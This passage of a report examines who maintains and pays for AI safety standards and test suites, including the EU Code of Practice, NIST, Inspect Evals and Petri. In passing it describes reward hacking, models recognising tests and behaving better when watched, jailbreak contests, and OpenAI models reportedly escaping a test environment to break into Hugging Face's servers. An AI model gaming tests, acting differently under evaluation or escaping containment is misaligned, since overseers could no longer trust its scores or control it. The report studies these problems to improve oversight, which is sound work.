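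Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They worked much faster than JTC 21, mainly because they didn't have to win a vote of national bodies. The AI Act makes the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, responsible for encouraging and facilitating revisions. Reviews are planned at least every two years, so the first should come by July 2027. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year, so those frameworks will probably change more often than the code.

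Two years is a long time between reviews in this field. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out after the code and before its first scheduled review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes them as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. A code can stay useful despite such changes if it requires companies to look for new dangers instead of listing the known ones, and the safety chapter largely takes that approach.

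In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary advice on how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. NIST committed to reviewing it with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, about the same interval as ISO's. It has since added companion documents, such as a 2024 profile on generative AI, without revising the main text. Politics can also prompt a revision, even when the text isn't out of date. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

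NIST is also trying to shorten the path to a formal standard. In its "zero drafts" pilot, announced in March 2025, the agency writes a thorough first draft and gives it to a standards body to finish. Before the handoff, NIST asks for topic suggestions, publishes a concept paper, collects comments, issues a draft and revises it over further rounds. People who would never join a standards committee can contribute by email. Because the standards body receives a nearly complete text, its members should be able to agree on it sooner.

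The pilot covers both public documentation of models and datasets and a general framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST released the first full public draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. Getting from the announcement to one full draft took 16 months, and a standards body still has to accept the text, change it as its members want and vote on it. The method helps with writing standards and may save time overall, but it does little for their upkeep, which passes to the body that adopts them.

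The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST, does the US government's testing of advanced models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until it took its current name in 2026. Its work includes developing evaluations, running them on American and foreign models, and representing US interests in standards bodies.

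*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million, with a request to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. IFP counted about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out the full AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The 2027 request would therefore pay for roughly the limited version. The same request would cut NIST's total laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, although NIST says it would protect its AI work.

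IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the centre could employ about 43 people on $15 million, or 31 on $11 million, if it spent nothing on computing or contractors. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number, but the team is small for the work it has.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director started in April 2026 and was gone within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. The same story put the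 centre's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The centre's chain of command is also changing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to two presidential advisers. Some critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others think being close to the president could bring it more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise funding. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

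The centre can rely on partners to build some tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the company's first under its partnership with the centre. Such a partnership can spare the government the cost of creating a test, but one of the partners will have to pay for each update.

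Another American standard is secret. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directed a small group of national security officials to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the work. Secrecy protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from reporting faults, which is one of the cheapest ways to maintain a test.

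### Industry groups

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for benchmarks of computing speed, maintains AILuminate. This benchmark grades a chatbot by how often it replies unsafely to thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps the prompts for official grades hidden so that developers can't train on them. It released version 1.0 in December 2024 and version 1.1, which added French, in February 2025. It later published a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

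AILuminate needs more upkeep than a written framework. Adding a language requires new prompts and new checks of the software that grades the responses, and hidden prompts need replacing if they leak. But because MLCommons numbers each version, readers can at least tell which one a score refers to. That was hard with the privately patched benchmarks that Chu and colleagues described.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff and its members' experts write reports on subjects such as how labs should assess dangerous capabilities. The reports record what the labs can agree on, which makes them useful to auditors and to people who write formal standards. They are dated rather than issued in numbered editions, so when practice changes, the forum tends to publish something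 new and leave the older report unchanged. Readers then have to work out which parts still hold. A planned industry-funded body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could take over some of this work.

The much newer Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. About a week later it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a set of guidelines for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation published the text as a request for comments, and anyone could respond on GitHub, the code-sharing site. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

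SAFE could become a source of revisions for other standards. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would look for safeguards that keep failing across its membership and base its recommendations on those failures. Most of the other maintainers covered here revise their standards after a fixed period or on request. With a steady supply of incident reports, they could revise them when a safeguard turned out not to work. But that depends on companies reporting their own failures, and with three leading labs absent, much of the most relevant evidence would be missing.

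### Documents that one company writes

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority, what the model should refuse and how honest it should be. Like labs' safety policies, these documents can become shared standards, because other developers can borrow the text and outside testers can check a model's behaviour against it.

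OpenAI released the February 2025 version of its Model Spec under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives copyright, and Anthropic did the same with the constitution it published in January 2026. Anyone can therefore reuse either text without permission or credit.

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and issued new versions in February, April, September, October and December 2025. It keeps the old versions online, so readers can compare them line by line. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 as a list of short principles, and replaced it in January 2026 with a long document that explains the reasoning behind its rules. Frequent revision helps a document keep up with new products, but it also means outside testers have to keep checking which version applied to the model they are testing.

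Anyone can suggest changes to either document, but the company that publishes it decides whether to make them. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people around the world on how models should behave and adopted some of their preferences. Anthropic collected comments on its constitution from outside experts and from Claude itself. Neither company gives outsiders a vote and, unlike an ISO committee, neither has to answer every comment.

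CC0 also does nothing to keep copies up to date. Suppose a smaller developer adopts the Model Spec of September 2025 as its own policy. When OpenAI fixes an ambiguous rule in October, the developer's copy stays the same until somebody there notices. If the developer finds a fault first, it has no duty to tell OpenAI. Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified version to publish their changes. CC0 does not, so although it helps a text spread widely, it is a poor way to get help maintaining it.

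### Missing maintainers, dates and budgets

The largest gap in formal standards is for the most capable models. JTC 21 is writing standards for high-risk systems, but no committee has the job of producing or maintaining harmonised standards for general-purpose models until the Commission requests them. For now, the Code of Practice is used instead. At JTC 21's pace, a request made at the start of 2027 would lead to the first standard taking legal effect in mid-2030.

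Many individual tests have no maintainer beyond the researchers who published them. Shared collections such as Inspect Evals have people whose job is to maintain them, but a benchmark published with a single paper often depends on one or two authors who have other work to do. Similarly, an adapted copy of a company's behaviour document may have an owner but nobody assigned to track changes in the original.

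More standards lack a revision date than have one. OpenAI and Anthropic can leave their documents unrevised indefinitely, and the Frontier Model Forum's reports have no expiry date. A revision date is a weak safeguard, since a committee can meet it by confirming an outdated text, but it does force someone to review the text. It also lets users see when a review is overdue.

Revising standards is harder to fund than writing them. JTC 21 has promised new versions of its standards but has the same limited pool of experts to write them. NIST describes zero drafts as a pilot and says it may revisit other topics if the project continues. The US testing centre depends on yearly appropriations, and even the most generous plan for it, which IFP estimates at $84 million, assumes that upkeep will be cheap. IFP expects that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates",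 so the engineers who build them can move on to other work.

Some test questions may stay correct for decades, such as those about the chemistry of nerve agents, which changes slowly. The software that runs a test becomes outdated much faster, and the test can become too easy for AI models just as quickly, as the saturated benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study suggest. If government tests age in the same way, a centre that moves its engineers to new projects after the first wave will soon have to move some of them back.

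## What does it take to maintain a shared collection of safety tests?

Maintaining a shared collection of safety tests takes a small team of engineers who keep working on it after launch, and someone who keeps paying them. Inspect Evals is the best-documented example, because its maintainers have published their methods, part of their budget and the reasons for most of their policy changes.

The collection, Inspect Evals, is separate from Inspect, the software framework that runs its tests. UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. Researchers use it to build a test from standard parts, mainly a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect Evals began that month as a handful of examples and officially launched in November. Jay, the head of technology for Inspect Evals, explained in a forum comment that separate teams run the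 two projects. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the institute develops the framework with Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. UK AISI hired Arcadia Impact in January 2025 to manage the collection.

Researchers at UK AISI, CAISI, RAND and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do) use Inspect Evals. Some run its tests to check their testing setup before they examine a new model, or to make sense of an odd result. Others copy the code. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI wrote in support of Arcadia Impact's funding appeal that CAISI had built its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, from the one in Inspect Evals. A mistake in the shared version could therefore have ended up in a US government test.

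### The maintainers' work

Most tests start as research code written to get results for one paper. Porting a test means rebuilding it from Inspect's parts so that it runs like the rest of the collection. Abbas and colleagues used a roadmap to choose which tests to port. It gave each published test a difficulty score and recorded which abilities the test covered. They gave some of the porting to their five-week volunteer groups. After a week of onboarding, each volunteer writes a plan for how the test will work and how to verify it, which the project manager and another volunteer review. The volunteers then write the code, check each other's work in pairs on part of the data, and submit the code with a report of the results.

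Volunteer labour still costs money. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported coordination of the groups, and UK AISI funded development and maintenance. If each volunteer ports one test and the project manager spends five weeks solely on this work, each test takes half a week to a week of the manager's time.

Reviewers have to decide whether a port gives the same results as the original test. The maintainers' rule is to run a leading model on part of the test and check that its score is within 5 per cent of the published one. Abbas and colleagues report that larger differences are fairly common, because papers often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Someone then has to work out whether the port is wrong or the paper left something out.

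Small samples make this harder. Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often stop at $100 or at 10 to 20 per cent of the data. Suppose a model's true score is 50 per cent, the margin means 5 percentage points, and the contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a perfect port would fall outside the margin roughly a quarter of the time. The reviewer would then be looking for a fault that didn't exist. A port with a real fault could also pass by luck. With 400 questions, a perfect port would fall outside the margin less than 5 per cent of the time, but the check would cost four times as much.

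Accepted tests still need repairs when outside software they depend on changes. In November 2026, every test in the collection except SciKnowEval ran on the two newest supported versions of the programming language Python. SciKnowEval relies on gensim, a text-analysis library that the collection can install only on older versions of Python. Somebody will eventually have to replace the library or retire the test.

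Silent errors take longer to find because the test still produces a score. If a tool an agent needs is set up wrongly, the agent fails tasks it could have done. In a test of dangerous abilities, that makes the model look safer than it is. Scores can also be too high when a model finds a way to earn marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The maintainers look for both problems by reading logs of what the model did, which is slow. When an agent fails every task, contributors have to read the logs by hand to check that an obvious fault in the test isn't the cause.

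Arcadia asked users for feedback in September 2025 and received detailed replies from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some didn't trust the ports enough to skip their own checks, so several organisations were repeating the same work. Users also wanted to change a test's scorer without editing its source code and to run hundreds of copies in parallel. Meeting these requests takes more than repairing broken tests, because a test written for a paper can work as intended and still be awkward to use before a model's release.

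After complaints about slow replies, the maintainers set themselves deadlines. They aim to respond to follow-up messages about code within 24 hours, and to new code and bug reports within three days, usually with a fix for the bug. They also keep spare time for urgent requests, which is easy to cut from a budget because it looks unused in a quiet week.

### The funding gap of autumn 2025

Arcadia had been running the project with 1.5 full-time staff and asked UK AISI to fund 3. The new contract, which provided about £53,000 for September to November 2025, paid for 1.2. The funding had shrunk partly because Arcadia now had to pay 20 per cent value-added tax out of the total.

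Arcadia calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering to meet its deadlines more than 80 per cent of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. Its appeal doesn't give a period for these hours, but they are probably weekly, since 1.2 people on a 37.5-hour week work 45 hours. The 68 hours don't cover growing demand, urgent requests or the improvements that users wanted.

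Arcadia asked for another $50,000 on Manifund, a site where "regrantors" choose which projects to fund with donors' money. This would bring its three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. A full year at that rate would cost £360,000, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate the appeal implies. Each full-time post would cost less than half of the $350,000 that IFP allows for a technical employee at the US testing centre.

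Several small grants covered the whole $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave $10,000 as a sign of support and wrote that the project was clearly valuable enough for a large funder to provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should eventually take over. The grants covered one quarter, and the full team would cost about as much as Hobbhahn's lower figure for a year.

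All the staffing and budget figures come from Arcadia, which was asking for money, and they don't fit together perfectly. The first £53,000 paid for 1.2 staff, at about £44,000 each for the quarter. The next £37,000 was supposed to pay for another 1.8, at less than £21,000 each. Tax and different rates for managers and part-time contractors may explain some of the difference, but the appeal gives no explanation. One contributor who wrote in support of the appeal reported that the maintainers had reviewed five of his six submissions within three working days, or 83 per cent, just above their target. Arcadia had chosen whom to ask for support, so this is weak evidence about typical service, but it suggests that the gap was more a threat to future work than a sign that service was already poor.

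### From a collection to a register

The collection kept growing by about five tests a month, and its structure made that growth expensive. All the tests shared one package, so any two could need incompatible versions of the same library. The 70 tests of July 2025 made 2,415 pairs that might conflict, and the 120 of May 2026 made 7,140. Most pairs never will, but the number of possible conflicts nearly tripled while the number of tests grew by about 70 per cent. (UK AISI has given a figure of more than 200 tests, probably because it counts the separate tasks that some tests contain.)

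The maintainers of Inspect Evals saw two trade-offs behind these problems. Fixing the exact version of every library makes results repeatable but creates conflicts in a shared package. Thorough checks give users confidence but make submitting a test slow and tiresome. In May 2026 the maintainers opened a register of tests that stay in their authors' repositories. They followed the example of Helm, a tool for installing software on servers, whose shared collection had also outgrown a single repository.

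The user guide for the Inspect Evals register sets out the new division of labour:

| Job | Before May 2026 | For tests on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Checking quality | Maintainers, before accepting the test | Automated checks cover the basics and users judge the rest |
| Repairing a fault | Mostly the maintainers | The author |
| Releasing a repair | Maintainers update the shared package | The author updates the test, then someone updates its listing |
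| Installing tests | One package contains them all | Users install each test separately |

The register avoids the extra upkeep that new tests would bring, but the maintainers still have to look after the more than 120 tests already in the package. Without the register, five more tests a month would have brought the total to about 180 by May 2027, and upkeep would have grown by about half if every test needs the same amount.

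Authors do most of the work that the maintainers avoid. They have to keep their code public, answer bug reports and document the test well enough for strangers to run it. Each listing points to one exact version of the code, which keeps results comparable, but people who follow the listing don't get an author's repair until somebody updates the listing. Pinning the version also doesn't preserve outside services that the test calls, such as the OpenAI judge models that TruthfulQA lost.

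Using the collection takes time, mainly for installing and checking tests. The old quality rules are now optional for authors, and the maintainers planned to show how well each registered test meets them so that users can decide which tests to trust. Suppose a proper check takes one day. When the maintainers did it, that day of work served everybody. If 20 organisations rely on a registered test and each checks it, they spend 20 days in total, none of which appears in the maintainers' budget. Published quality scores would reduce this duplication, provided users believe them.

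Software does some of the checking. When someone proposes a new listing or a significant change to one, Anthropic's Claude reads the code to check that it can run, matches its description, and contains no dangers such as credential theft or hidden cryptocurrency mining. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. These checks run only when someone proposes a change, so they would miss a repository that its author deletes a year later.

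### Fewer contributors and a new maintainer

After the switch, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed community bug fixes to the older tests and promised a review within a couple of days. By 23 November 2026, the maintainers had limited code changes to pre-approved contributors. The notice in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says they ask everyone else for logs to help them understand how serious a fault is and what caused it, but it doesn't say why they refuse other people's code.

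The work of reviewing code is a likely reason. Arcadia had already reported that review accounted for much of the growing workload, and AI coding agents have made code much easier to write without making it equally easy to check. The contribution guide encouraged people to use such agents but required a human to review and test the code before submission. Contributors were also asked not to let an AI answer the maintainers' comments for them. These rules suggest that some people were sending work they hadn't read, though the guide doesn't mention any cases.

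Refusing outside code saves maintainers time only when writing a fix takes less effort than reviewing someone else's. That is probably true of many small bugs, particularly for maintainers who use coding agents. It is less likely for a bug that takes days to understand, where an outsider may have done most of the hard work. One contributor with a small grant had 25 changes accepted into Inspect Evals, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*. The maintainers can keep such contributors by approving them, but newcomers now have fewer ways to prove themselves.

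By that November release, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had become the maintainer. The release notice mentions Arcadia Impact only as having helped found the project, alongside UK AISI and the Vector Institute. Jay had mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia was still in charge. UK AISI is still the listed author of the package, and the code is still in the British government's GitHub account.

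### Petri's move from Anthropic to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, Anthropic also changed who maintains Petri, a free tool for finding troubling behaviour in language models, such as deception or help with harmful requests. The user supplies a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An "auditor" model then plays the people and tools in that scenario while the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether a model would sabotage AI research.

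Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the tool would be independent of any AI lab and people would see its results as neutral and credible. The argument is reasonable because Petri compares models from competing companies. In January 2026, Anthropic had published a comparison in which its own Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the strongest results. A competitor has more reason to accept such a ranking if Anthropic doesn't control the test. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) made a similar point and added that the move could help Meridian present Petri as a common resource.

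Anthropic did not cite cost as a reason for transferring Petri, but the transfer also changed who is responsible for its upkeep. In the five-lab model, the lab that gains most from a test pays to maintain it. Anthropic was in that position with Petri because it had written the tool and used it on every new model. It can now keep using Petri while another organisation manages the repairs.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* names Meridian's funders. Anthropic made no public commitment to provide money, staff or bug reports when it handed Petri over, though it may still do so. Meridian's site describes Anthropic's part as work "originally done" by its alignment team, and presents Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and UK AISI's red team, so the British government also contributes to the tool.

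Maintainers of a test valued for its neutrality have good reason to publish who funds their work. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, lists its larger clients. One is OpenAI, which commissioned a 2026 audit of the data in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Because OpenAI's models are also evaluated on the test, the disclosure lets readers judge how much that relationship matters.

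Meridian's founder, J.J. Allaire, created Inspect, the software Petri now runs on, so the people who maintain the test also understand that software. Inspect Evals moved responsibility the other way, from a central team to the people who wrote each test. A register like this suits authors who will maintain their tests for years. Transferring a test makes more sense for a company that no longer wants to run it, or whose rivals wouldn't trust it to.

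### Why tests age faster than ordinary software

Like other software, safety tests can stop working when the programs they depend on change. They can also stop measuring what they are meant to measure, even though the code still runs. This can happen when AI models improve, have been exposed to the answers, or detect that they are being tested.

Saturation, which affected nearly half of the benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, is the easiest of these to notice. The maintainers of Inspect Evals prefer tests on which leading models still score poorly, or at least have clearly different scores. That helps when they choose a new test, but a test that was hard when they added it can become easy within a year or two.

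Contamination is harder to detect, and Abbas and colleagues called it a persistent challenge in 2025. Keeping questions private helps, but each research group restricts access in its own way, which made it difficult to get results on private tests for Inspect Evals. Abbas and colleagues proposed a trusted central system for holding private questions. That system would also have to be maintained, and it would need an operator that every lab trusted.

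Jay suggests asking, before publishing any test, whether it would be acceptable for AI companies to train on it. Training on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty may be acceptable because practice could improve how models behave, though the score would become a worse guide to situations outside the test. Training on an advanced mathematics test may not be acceptable if the test mainly helps companies increase a model's abilities.

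The best measurements of how models recognise tests come from Petri. Capable models often notice artificial details in a scenario, and if they behave better as a result, the test makes them look safer than they are. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two remedies on ten models. One was to rewrite unconvincing scenarios, for example by adding specific names and places and removing language that implied nobody was watching. The other was a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version if it seems unrealistic.

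The rewritten scenarios lowered the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 21.7 per cent, and the filter lowered it by 37.2 per cent. Together they lowered it by 47.3 per cent, close to the 51 per cent expected if they worked independently. Each therefore seems to catch problems that the other misses, but about half of the recognition remained with both in place. The researchers had worked mainly from cases in which a model said outright that it was in a test. They expected the changes to reduce unspoken recognition too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

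New models can undo some of this work. In the same results, Gemini 3 Pro was notably more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to say that it was being tested, although still much less likely than recent Claude models. Petri's third major version, which came out in May 2026, seven months after Petri was first released, introduced an add-on called Dish. Dish runs a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the company uses in its real product. This should remove many giveaways, but the test then needs updating whenever the product changes.

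Repairing a test can create new faults. Making the scenarios realistic often meant that an opportunity to misbehave appeared later and among more ordinary material. Some models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that these models had probably missed or ignored the opportunity. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have thought the models had become more cautious.

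Tests also contain assumptions about how people use models. In summer 2026, UK AISI reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A limit that was more than enough for an older agent may hide what a newer one can do. Petri's auditor was also able to write the opening words of a model's answer to see how it would continue, but Meridian now leaves that feature off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

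Each significant revision to a test makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Inspect Evals therefore asks contributors to give a test a new version number whenever a change could affect results. This only works if people record which version they ran and under what conditions, and often they don't, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The charity gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that had designed a common format for test results, which CAISI has adopted. The grant pays for a new public dashboard, which fits the usual preference for funding new projects over maintaining existing ones.

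Version numbers show when two scores aren't comparable, but someone has to rerun the tests to get comparable ones. Petri 2.0 had 181 scenarios, 70 of them new. Anthropic ran each scenario with two auditor models and had three judges score every conversation, which produced 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each model tested. After the next revision, someone would have to repeat this for every older model in the comparison, and some may no longer be available.

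## What do contributors get for their work?

Most people who write formal AI standards do it on an employer's salary, and the employer gets a say in the text. Other contributors get some mix of small grants, bounties, paper authorship and better job prospects. These rewards mostly favour new work over upkeep, and several are never given for upkeep.

| Reward | Who receives it | What it pays for |
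|---|---|---|
| Salary | Staff of companies, governments and a few non-profits | Both, for as long as the employer cares |
| Influence over the text | Regular committee members and their employers | New standards and revisions, but not repairs to tests |
| Grants and travel money | Individual experts and engineers | Both, usually for a few months |
| Bounties and prizes | People who build a test or break a model | New work |
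| Authorship and citations | People named on the first paper | New work |
| Skills and job prospects | Mainly people early in their careers | Mostly new work |

### Salaries and a say in the text

ISO and IEC say their experts are "drawn directly from the industrial, technical, and business sectors" that need a standard and will later use it (quoted in ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation*, 2025). ISO/IEC's procedural rules count the experts' time and travel as part of a standard's total cost. The experts' employers probably pay for most of that time and travel.

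In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents Europe's trade unions in JTC 21, estimated that work on each standard takes two to ten hours a month. The stage when the committee settles proposed changes to a draft takes the most time. A standard in a new area like AI needs close to five years, so one standard would take an expert 120 to 600 hours. An organisation wanting to help write every AI standard relevant to its mission would probably need more than one full-time person.

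Civil society representatives told the institute that they had to attend nearly every meeting to have any influence. A large company can spare someone for that, but none of the civil society organisations in a small survey was certain that it could. All of them had relevant expertise but took no part in JTC 21. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also gives lack of resources as a common reason academics stay away.

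A few non-profits pay for this work. SaferAI employs a head of standardisation, James Gealy, who contributes to JTC 21 and SC 42. *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised eight- to twelve-month jobs at the AI Standards Lab for research analysts to draft text for JTC 21 at $25 to $35 an hour.

A salary can pay for maintaining a standard as easily as for drafting one. The chance to influence the text is an incentive for one kind of maintenance, revising a formal standard. A revision reopens the text, so a company that wanted a say in the first edition has a reason to send someone back.

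### Grants for experts and engineers

The EU's StandICT projects, which support European specialists in information technology standards, pay some experts who have no employer willing to cover the whole cost. The 2026 edition ran nine calls between May 2023 and June 2025 and funded 342 of 961 applications with €2.9 million, or about €8,550 each, according to StandICT.eu. AI was the most popular subject, with 66 awards.

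Its successor runs until 2029. StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme* offers an expert up to €10,000 for up to nine months of sustained work, such as chairing a working group, or up to €5,000 for up to three months on a specific task, such as commenting on a draft. One person can receive at most €50,000 over the three years. The programme also offers up to €50,000 to organisations that host international standards meetings in Europe, which should save local experts some travel.

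A grant of €10,000 over nine months pays about €111 an hour to someone who spends ten hours a month on one standard, but someone who works on standards full time would get roughly €1,100 a month, which few experts could live on. The grants therefore suit people who already have other income. In the second call, which closed in April 2026 and emphasised AI, small and medium-sized companies received 32 per cent of the 78 awards, academics and IT consultancies 23 per cent each, and large companies 4 per cent, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2*.

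The grants can pay for upkeep, but fellows in the 2026 edition had 243 recorded contributions to new standards and 84 to revisions. These numbers cover all the programme's subjects, and a young field like AI has few old standards to revise, so they don't prove that experts or evaluators prefer new work. The bigger problem for upkeep is that each edition of StandICT ends. In a planned EU call for 2027, bidders are asked to take the earlier projects into account, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, but an expert can't count on a grant when a standard next comes up for review.

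Engineers who work on test software have a similar problem. Anthony Duong, the contributor with 25 accepted changes to Inspect Evals, received two instalments of $10,000 through Manifund for work on Inspect and related projects. He had estimated that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month. He worked for seven months instead of the planned two, and went unpaid for five of them while he looked for longer-term funding. In that time maintainers accepted 56 of his changes across four projects.

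Duong's grant paid for his time rather than a particular product, so he could build features, fix bugs and work through lists of known faults when he had nothing more urgent to do. This kind of grant suits maintenance well, but Duong's ran out after two months, and new bugs kept appearing after that.

### Bounties, prizes and authorship

A bounty pays for a finished piece of work. In late 2024 the UK AI Security Institute offered one for tests of whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing costs and then built the test. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, once the submission met its criteria. The lowest of those hourly rates was nearly four times the AI Standards Lab's highest.

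The announcement does not mention paying authors to maintain a test after the institute accepts it. A longer contract can cover maintenance, and the institute also buys evaluations through such contracts. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK.

Prizes are even more closely tied to new work. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules, offered $171,800 in prizes for a contest that had judges from the institute. Half of the money was awarded through leaderboards that ranked entrants by their number of successful attacks. A contest like this can produce plenty of material for a safety test in a few weeks, but somebody else has to check later whether the old attacks are still useful for testing newer models.

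Some benchmarks have offered contributors both money and authorship. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge released in 2025, by offering $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper to people who supplied accepted questions. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, later estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it examined. People who correct an answer key after publication usually get no authorship credit on the original paper.

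People who write formal standards get even less credit as authors. An ISO standard names the committee but not the people who drafted it, so an academic who spends 600 hours on one gets no publication from it.

### Why people contribute unpaid

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole treated an unpaid contribution to free software as an ordinary economic choice. Programmers give up time they could spend on other work and may get an immediate benefit, such as fixing a bug that was hindering them. Other benefits come later, mainly job offers and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole called these later benefits a signalling incentive because they depend on other people seeing how good the programmer is. The incentive is stronger when the people the programmer wants to impress can see the work, when effort greatly affects the result, and when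 the result is a good indication of talent.

By these criteria, creating a new safety test is a good use of a contributor's time. The test has a name and usually a paper, and it shows that its author can design an experiment. Much upkeep is a poor use of time, since repairing a script shows little about the person who did it.

Organisations use this incentive to recruit contributors. Duong listed "career capital" among the aims of his grant application. In *Research Volunteers*, the AI Standards Lab offers unpaid helpers career capital and new skills. Volunteers begin by spending two to five hours a week reviewing other people's drafts, and can move on to five to ten hours a week writing their own. This makes writing a reward for reviewing, which helps get the less popular task done. But people who volunteer to get a job will often leave when they get one, and the project then has to train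 somebody else.

Unpaid maintenance is normal in open-source software. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to look after packages its customers used, found in 2024 that 60 per cent of the maintainers it surveyed were unpaid. Paid maintainers were more likely to follow good security and maintenance practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that result, and better-run projects may have found it easier to attract money.

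### Does payment drive volunteers away?

Paying people for work they used to do for nothing can backfire if the money changes how they see the work. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which Israeli school pupils collected donations for charity. Pupils whom the researchers paid 1 per cent of what they raised collected less than unpaid pupils. Those paid 10 per cent collected more than those paid 1 per cent, but no more than the unpaid pupils.

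Debian, a free operating system built largely by volunteers, is a closer parallel to standards work. In 2006 some of its supporters raised money to pay two release managers to work full time for a month each, so that the next version would come out in December. Other developers resented seeing colleagues paid for the kind of work they did for free, and some cut back their own unpaid work. The release came out the following April, but Debian had missed release dates before, so the payments may not have caused the delay.

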